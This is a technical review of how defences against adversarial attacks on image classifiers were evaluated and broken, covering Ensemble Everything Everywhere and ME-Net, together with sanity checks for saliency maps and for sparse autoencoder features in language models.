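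| Version | CIFAR-10: headline | CIFAR-10: survived | CIFAR-100: headline | CIFAR-100: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network | 41.44% | 21.88% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 53.12% | 43.75% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three snapshots of one network | 67.97% | 59.38% | 47.66% | 37.50% |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88% | 68.75% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The best adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The new defence seemed to match them on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100 without training on any attacked images. With a little adversarial training, its reported scores rose to 78.13% and 51.28%. Its CIFAR-10 scores come from only 128 images, so chance could move them by about eight points either way.

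The third row of the table should have raised some suspicion. Combining three snapshots from the end of one training run increased the headline figure on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%. These snapshots are nearly the same network, so an image that fools one will probably fool the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found the gain somewhat surprising. The gain makes more sense if CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without making them much rarer.

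In one check for gradient masking, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average, in a self-ensemble that had received light adversarial training. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the check could not rule out masking in the full defence, because this model still had random inputs, which can also mask gradients, and its adversarial training may have given it some real robustness.

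Starting from test photographs, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took 400 gradient steps on the defended network towards another class, with a budget of up to 128/255. A pear gained a dark edge that split it into two apples, a cloud became snow on a mountain, and an elephant became a green, spiky dinosaur. The same procedure produced recognisable objects from a plain grey square. It produced only suggestive patterns with the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network of the time.

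### How the adaptive attack worked

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested the defence. They plotted how the loss changed around an image and found sharp spikes where an attacker would want a steady slope. They also ran a unit test for attacks, which sets up a case where an adversarial example is known to exist and checks whether the attack finds it. A reliable attack should pass almost every time, but the pass rate against this defence was 60%.

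Part of the trouble came from the random noise and shifts, which give a different gradient every time. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws before taking each step:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

Here *f*(*x*, *r*ᵢ) is the defence's output when its random choices are fixed at the *i*th draw, *r*ᵢ. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, while the random part has a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average over 40 draws gives it 74%. With this averaging, an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount would make about six times as much progress per step. Running the attack many times without averaging is a poor substitute, because every run still follows unreliable gradients.

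The original tests used a version of AutoAttack that made some allowance for randomness, but it still had to follow gradients through CrossMax. In the example with three predictors, the median for dog comes from the predictor with logits (3, 1), so the gradient passes through that predictor alone. The gradient doesn't reflect changes that push the first predictor towards "dog", and the next step can undo the attacker's success against the third. As the image changes, another predictor can supply the median, and the gradient suddenly switches to that one.

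Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a simpler rule while searching for adversarial examples. With an average, for example, every predictor contributes to every step, so the search can look for one change that fools them all. CrossMax offers no protection against such a change, because if every predictor is fooled into ranking dog first, dog's final value is 0 and no other class can score higher. A real attack needn't fool every predictor, but the example shows why attacking an easier version of the defence can also defeat the original.

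The corrected attack reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The team used 100 test images from each dataset, so the final figures are uncertain by six or seven points, but the falls are far larger than that. Ordinary networks usually score about zero at this budget, so the defence may provide some robustness, but much less than it appeared to under AutoAttack.

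Ranking the CIFAR-100 networks' robustness by their pictures would have given the wrong order. The multi-resolution network produced better pictures than the adversarially trained network, which had a robust accuracy of 42.67%. That figure is also an upper bound, but adversarial training has held up well against adaptive attacks.

Some of the perturbations that fooled the defence still looked meaningful, but others did not. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that it never applied to this defence, because attacks on it don't "typically" look human-interpretable. That reply removes most of the hypothesis's practical value. Finding out what attacks on a model typically look like requires attacks strong enough to find its weaknesses, and those attacks also measure its robustness directly.

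Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-looking gradients do not guarantee robustness, and cite Ganz and colleagues in support. The citation is mistaken because Ganz and colleagues argued from their training experiments that such gradients do promote robustness. The broken defence is better evidence for the conclusion.

### The error in the first attack

The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, had reported an even larger fall, to 4% on CIFAR-10 and nearly zero on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that this attack had altered the images by more than its stated limit of 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit to the previous round's altered image instead of the original photograph, so the changes could add up to more than the limit.

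The changes therefore added up over the rounds. When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could have changed a pixel by as much as 160/255, which is twenty times the limit and enough to cover the photograph in visible noise. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within days of learning about it. The revised evaluation of February 2025 explains the error and gives the figures of 10.9% and 13.6%.

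The error mattered because a defence with 14% robust accuracy differs from one with almost none, but it accounts for only a small part of the original result. On CIFAR-10, correcting the error raised the final accuracy by about seven points, and the corrected attack still lowered accuracy by about 51 points.

Fort also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weak demonstration version from a public notebook. He used all 54 layers of a larger network and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, with attacks that stayed within 8/255. He gives few details of the test, and no independent evaluation of this stronger model seems to have appeared. If the figure is right, the stronger model is more robust than the demonstration version. The figure is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper, and a better attack could lower it further. Fort accepts that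 the defence is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks that stay within the limit.

### Two images and a lecture audience

Fort also argues that an attack should not count as successful if it changes what people see too. Benchmarks rely on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never does this. If an attack makes a house look like a road to people as well as to the model, the model is not wrong to change its answer. It shares our sensitivity to the change, since its label and ours have changed together.

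To show that an attack on a model can also mislead people, Fort presented two altered images during a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. The attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. He gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from, and they mostly chose the same wrong answers as the model.

This is weak evidence about the defence as a whole. Fort chose the images, and although he writes that such cases were not infrequent among his successful attacks, he gives no count. He also doesn't report how many people answered or how they labelled the unaltered photographs. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels across, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. A short list of classes can also lead people to a label they wouldn't have thought of themselves. A better test would take a random sample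 of successful attacks, show some people the original images and others the altered ones, and let everyone choose from the full list of classes.

Still, Fort is right that the benchmark's assumption can fail. Bartoldson and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of their attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer looked like the original class. This suggests that a model that agreed perfectly with people would score about 90% on those images, not 11%. Changes in human perception could explain the whole fall in accuracy under the corrected attack only if people had switched to the wrong label on about half of the CIFAR-10 images and a third of the CIFAR-100 images. That seems unlikely, especially since some of the successful perturbations did not look meaningful.

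### ME-Net

A similar case occurred five years earlier. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed deleting random pixels from an image and filling the gaps before classifying it. Matrix estimation, the "ME" in the name, treats the image as a grid of numbers and guesses the missing ones. It relies on the fact that a few simple patterns can reproduce most of a natural image. For the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five such patterns capture 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values). The team hoped that the deletions would break up the pattern an attacker had added while the reconstruction preserved the object.

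The ME-Net paper reported 40.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding adversarial training raised this to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same type of network.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared ME-Net's reconstructions of a clean image and an attacked one. The difference followed the large shapes in the photograph. They called it "well aligned with human perception" and wrote that they would therefore expect ME-Net to be more robust. But the reconstruction step builds every image from a few simple patterns, so the difference between two reconstructions will tend to be simple too. That difference could have looked much the same whatever the classifier had learned.

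The team knew about gradient masking and used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, treating that step as if it returned the image unchanged. They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. These attacks left the version without adversarial training at 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy, and neither did better than the plain BPDA attack. An attack that exploits knowledge of a defence should normally do better than one that doesn't, so this suggested that the two attacks were badly designed.

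Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noticed that the attacks did not average over the random deletions at each step. They repeated the published attack on a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method, and accuracy fell to 35%, in line with the original results. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random sets of deletions, accuracy fell to 15%. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because ME-Net was trained against the same weak attack, so the network never learned to resist the strongest adversarial examples. The improved attack also reduced accuracy to 13% on a version with the original reconstruction method.

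While looking for bugs in their own attack, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed the preprocessing from ME-Net and attacked the classifier directly. The classifier had received ordinary training on damaged and reconstructed images, with no adversarial training. Its gradients were still "highly interpretable", and the team couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%. The network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255 also had human-looking gradients, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 4.5%. Both networks had some robustness, but far less than good adversarial training provides.

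The makers of Sabre, a later defence that preprocesses images in a similar way to ME-Net, repeated the mistake. They knew that ME-Net had failed. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), they did not try the kind of attack that had defeated it, although Sabre had a very similar gradient problem.

### Large changes and small ones

A large attack on a model can turn a picture of a pear into a convincing apple even if a small attack still fools the model easily. Suppose the model's logit for "pear" is 2 higher than its logit for "apple". Drawing a dark line down the fruit narrows the gap by 0.5 for every 8/255 of contrast. A faint pattern of static narrows it by 3 at a strength of 8/255, but making the static stronger has no further effect. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use the static to change the answer to "apple" without a person noticing.

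If the budget is raised to 128/255 and the attack keeps increasing the score for "apple", the static soon reaches its full effect. The attack then puts the rest of the budget into the line, which can reach a contrast of 120/255. The final picture contains both the static and the line, but a person sees only two apples. The picture correctly shows that the model responds to the shape of an apple, but not that it also responds to static or that static alone would have been enough.

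Taking many gradient steps can also make a picture look more human. Suppose each of 400 gradients contains a consistent part of size 0.1, which depicts the object, and a random part of size 1. Any single gradient looks like static. Over 400 steps, the consistent parts add up to 40, while the random parts mostly cancel and add up to about 20, so the object becomes twice as strong as the noise.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* uses random shifts of up to three pixels. Averaging a gradient over these shifts blurs its finest details and leaves broader shapes, which people recognise more easily. Some of this blurring reflects real protection, because the shifts also weaken an attacker's finest patterns. But noise, shifts and several resolutions can make pictures look natural even without a robust model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all three in the image search and obtained recognisable pictures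 from ordinary classifiers.

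## Explanations that look right even for a random model

Some saliency maps, like some generated pictures, look meaningful whatever the model has learned. An easy way to test for this is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, nothing the network learned was needed to produce the original.

### What each kind of map computes

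A unit in an image network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, the units apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. The common saliency maps start from the logit of one class and differ in how they trace it back to the pixels.

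- The *plain gradient* is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value. *Integrated Gradients*, a close relative, averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- *SmoothGrad* averages a map over many noisy copies of the image.
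- *Guided backpropagation* follows the gradient calculation backwards through the network but discards every negative value that arrives at a ReLU.
- *Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels are coarse grids recording where certain patterns occur. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that channel, adds the channels up and removes negative values. The result is a blurred heat map. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

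Guided backpropagation needs a closer look, because most of the later dispute concerns it. Let *y* be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and *R* the gradient arriving at that ReLU on the way back. The ordinary calculation passes *R* on if *y* is positive and stops it otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

$$R_{\text{passed on}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R$$

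Suppose a network has two bright pixels, *a* and *b*, and two units, *h*₁ = max(0, 2*a*) and *h*₂ = max(0, 2*b*). Its cat logit is 3*h*₁ − *h*₂ and its dog logit is *h*₁ − 3*h*₂. The plain gradient is (6, −2) for cat and (2, −6) for dog, so the two maps differ. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradients and gives (6, 0) for cat and (2, 0) for dog, which become identical maps after the usual rescaling for display.

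### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layer nearest the output and redrew the maps, then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

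They measured how similar each new map was to the original in four ways. The first two are rank correlations, which measure whether the same pixels rank high in both maps, one calculated with the signs of the values and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by average brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To find out what unrelated maps would score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

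The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the team randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps showed no change however many layers were randomised. Grad-CAM's result depends somewhat on the measure, because its SSIM scores on Inception were as high as those of the two methods that failed.

After several blocks of layers were randomised, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still produced maps in which the bird in a photograph was visible, and the unsigned rank correlation with the original maps stayed high. The signed correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the class no longer matched, a change that a person looking only at brightness would miss.

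### Randomising the labels

A second test keeps the training but removes the connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks were no more accurate than chance.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly, but it still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten 0. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the digit. An analyst who saw only these maps might well have thought they were sensible explanations, even though the network had learned no rule for telling digits apart.

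Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. The black pixels around an MNIST digit are zero, so the product is zero there and only the digit can remain. In one experiment, replacing the gradient with random numbers still gave a result dominated by the structure of the input.

### Edges without a model

The team also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like those of guided backpropagation and even highlighted parts of the object that seemed relevant to the label. Someone who already knows that a photograph shows a bird will easily accept its outline as the reason for the answer "bird".

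A very small network shows how a gradient can pick out edges without any training. It has one filter with 3 by 3 weights *w*, a ReLU at each position and an output that adds everything up. Away from the border, nine positions of the filter cover each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is

$$s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots + s_9 w_9$$

where *w*₁ to *w*₉ are the filter's weights, and each *s* is 1 if the ReLU is on at the position where that weight covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. In an even area such as a clear sky, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient has the same value throughout. Along an outline, some are on and others off, which gives different values there. The outline therefore appears even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they worked it out only for this one.

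### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation produces such clear pictures. They began with a network of one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and random weights leading to the logits. A filter responds to a patch of the image only if the dot product of its weights and the patch's pixels is positive, so the filters that respond resemble the patch, on average, more than the others do.

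For a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and filters whose two weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only filters with a positive first weight respond. Their first weight averages about 0.8 and their second averages 0, so the average responding filter is (0.8, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative multipliers, so it multiplies each responding filter by a positive number and adds up the results. With enough filters, the sum reproduces the patch, and the patches together approximately reproduce the image, with the same result for every class.

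The plain gradient keeps the negative multipliers. In a random network, negative multipliers are as common as positive ones, so the copies of the patch cancel out and leave noise.

Recovering an image this way takes few filters because each filter covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. When each unit in a network connected to the whole image instead, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

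Training does affect the map. In VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph when the weights were random, but dropped much of the background when they were trained. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, so patches without those patterns disappear. Nearly all of this filtering happens in the convolutional layers, and replacing the trained weights in the later, fully connected layers with random ones barely changed the map.

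That finding conflicts with the claim that guided backpropagation maps do not change at all. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced part of the conflict to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. The bug may also have affected a striking example in Adebayo and colleagues' paper, in which the guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray looked virtually the same for a trained network and a random one. Sixt and colleagues reproduced the failure for later layers with their own code, so that failure does not depend on the bug.

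An adversarial example shows why the later layers matter. Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to change VGG-16's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so it could not help explain why the network changed its answer.

### How information from later layers disappears

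Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that send a modified quantity backwards through the network instead of the gradient. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with a relevance score at the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer. Some popular versions of LRP count only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues showed mathematically why those versions lose information about the class being explained.

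If only positive contributions count, each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose two classes start with opposite scores, (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, and every layer applies the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer the scores are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After two they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to 30% of what it was, so after five layers their maps would look the same even though the classes started as opposites.

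Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{T}$$

Multiplying any vector by this matrix gives the fixed vector *c* times some number. People rescale saliency maps before displaying them, which removes that number, so the displayed map is always *c*. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the original vector can still have some influence on the map, but this influence fades with depth.

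To measure the loss in real networks, the team sent random relevance scores backwards from the last layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and compared the results near the input. For most of the modified methods, the results from two unrelated starting points had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. As a result, VGG-16's LRP maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

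DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image, was the only modified method that passed. It keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT maps also lost the class information, as the theory predicts. Guided backpropagation instead loses class information by discarding negative values during the backward pass, so the rank-one proof does not apply to it.

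Few people noticed this fault, partly because most test photographs contain a single object. An outline of the only animal in the picture looks like a good explanation for whichever animal the network names. Sixt and colleagues add that the fault may do little harm in some uses. For example, researchers have applied LRP to brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where small local features predict the disease and there is no second object to confuse the explanation.

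### Whether the test picked the wrong task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original experiments could reject a good method. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so even a random network might respond to the digit. A correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit as well. The two maps would then agree even if the method described both networks accurately.

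They therefore made tasks in which a trained network, but not a random one, should respond to one part of an image. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning covered both photographs. In another task, they added rectangles or circles to digits and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each network.

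These examples show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but they don't contradict the finding about later layers. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained filters remove parts of the picture, and a network trained to ignore baboons could have filters that remove the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld replaced whole networks, so their tests could not show whether the map would change if only the last layer were changed. They also judged the maps by eye from a small number of examples.

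The result of the weight test also depends on the network's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three systems that find and label objects in photographs. They scored how much the maps changed, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The scores rest on people's judgements of 15 detections, but EfficientDet-D0's design explains its high score. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

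### Noise passes, and random layers preserve a lot

A more technical objection concerns the similarity measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that SSIM rewards noisy maps. For two patches *A* and *B*, it multiplies a score for how closely their averages match by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

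where var is the variance within a patch, cov is the covariance between the two patches and *C* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, which makes the product tiny. A "saliency map" made of fresh random numbers each time would therefore pass the test perfectly, although it contains no information about any network. Ordinary gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may account for part of their good results.

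Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place, because the untouched lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of an image and weakly to others. Suppose the activations in one region are ten times as large as those in another region of the same size. If the strong region contributes positively to a unit with random weights, the weak region will contribute more only about 3% of the time. In a photograph of a man holding a fish, the fish's outline may therefore remain important and the lake behind it unimportant even after the classifier on top has become random, and a faithful map should show this.

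Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs. A map that changed completely would therefore have overstated how much the network had changed.

The signs of the values matter here too. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test if the signs are kept. This agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported. But many people display the maps without signs, and those maps can still mislead.

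Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when a network's predictions do. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, and they recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect. That seems right, because a larger change is not better if noise causes it, and a small change may be accurate if the network itself has changed little.

The evidence that guided backpropagation doesn't explain class decisions is still strong, because it doesn't depend on the disputed rankings. Theory and experiment both indicate that, on common ReLU classifiers, the map barely depends on the last layers or the chosen class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses it as the example of a method that fails sanity checks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*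 (2025) is more favourable, arguing that maps from this family of methods represent the information a network takes from the input, not the importance of each pixel. On that reading, the maps may still be useful, but they don't explain why a network chose one class over another.

### The same test for features in language models

The problem also arises with language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rebuilds a language model's internal activations by adding a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many appear to stand for something recognisable, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

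In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word), and randomised everything else. A second randomised the embeddings too. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred.

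A language model scored 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. For each feature, it read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge which ones had the right tokens marked. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider on the smallest models.

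The features themselves were different. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe correctly, but it only detects a word. A random network can carry that information because a word has the same embedding every time it appears, which is also why the control did so badly.

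Heap and colleagues detected this difference, which the standard scores had missed, with a fairly simple measure. They checked how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the random models but grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later features represented more abstract ideas.

Other results suggest that the failure depends on the setting. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be an unusually easy case, because individual words are rare and already have meanings, while a useful chess concept need not be rare.

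### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random values and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

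The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged over three training runs. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, with 0.50 being the score from guessing. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

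| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong, because their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did so on every measure. Across three model layers and two types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

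The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions had room to learn a good deal. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of these activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline because its directions never changed, which also makes its probing score of 0.692 more surprising.

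An experiment with artificial data avoids this difficulty because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. The team presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

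They also compared trained autoencoders with random ones on features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some trained features responded to clearer visual concepts, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous, and trained features were not always clearly different from random ones.

### Choosing a baseline for input gradients

An explanation can look human because of the input or the method used, so it is evidence about a model only if the same method gives a different result on a random model. The plain input gradient meets that condition fairly well. It looked like noise in Nie and colleagues' random VGG-16, so when an adversarially trained network's gradient follows the outline of a dog, the training is the likely source. Guided backpropagation, or multiplying the gradient by the photograph, could produce the same outline in an untrained network.

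## Whether saliency maps mark what the model uses

A randomisation test can show that a saliency map depends on the model, but not that it marks the pixels the model uses. The plain input gradient passes these tests, and people usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested that assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and found that it often fails for ordinary networks but holds fairly well for adversarially trained ones.

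### Keeping the top pixels or the bottom ones

An obvious test is to blank out the pixels with large gradients and see whether accuracy falls. But a half-blank photograph is unlike anything the network met in training, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues had avoided this problem by training a new network on the blanked images. Shah and colleagues' test, DiffROAR, does so twice. It ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient. One new network then trains on images that keep only the top *k* per cent of pixels, and another on images that keep only the bottom *k* per cent. All other pixels become zero. The score is the difference in test accuracy:

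$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients carry more information about the label than those with the largest.

Ordinary ResNets scored negatively on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever *k* was below about 40. On small pictures of clothing, the gradients of simpler ordinary networks did no better than a random ranking. The assumption held only on house numbers. Adversarially trained networks scored positively on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the perturbation budget used in training. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training with a budget of 6/255.

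DiffROAR shows which pixels help a new network, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the new network may learn different features from the old one. A map that outlined the object in every photograph would probably score well whatever the model used. Srinivas and Fleuret had already found that another network's gradients can identify dispensable pixels better than a network's own.

### A dataset with a known answer

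Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square patch of lines that has nothing to do with the label. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so they must have been using the digit.

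The gradients of ordinary networks nonetheless marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit was always in the upper block, and the gradients of ordinary networks marked only the digit too. The gradient for one image also marks places where the informative part appears in other images, an effect Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and LRP all showed the same leakage on ordinary networks.

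The team also checked whether the poor gradients were left over from the random initial weights. On four datasets, gradient values before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large. This suggests that the leftover noise described by Melamed and colleagues contributes little to the gradients of these networks.

### What the team proved about leakage

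Their proof uses a simpler task. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign is the label, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five numbers always gives the right label, but its gradient is 1 at all five places, whichever one holds the nonzero number.

Earlier theory shows that if training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that at least one such classifier has this kind of gradient, equally large at every place where the signal could appear and zero elsewhere. They didn't prove that training always reaches that classifier.

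For adversarial training they have only a conjecture. Up to a constant factor, the classifier they expect is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

A place affects this output only if its value is larger than 1/3 or smaller than −1/3. Empty places therefore have no gradient, so the map marks only the signal.

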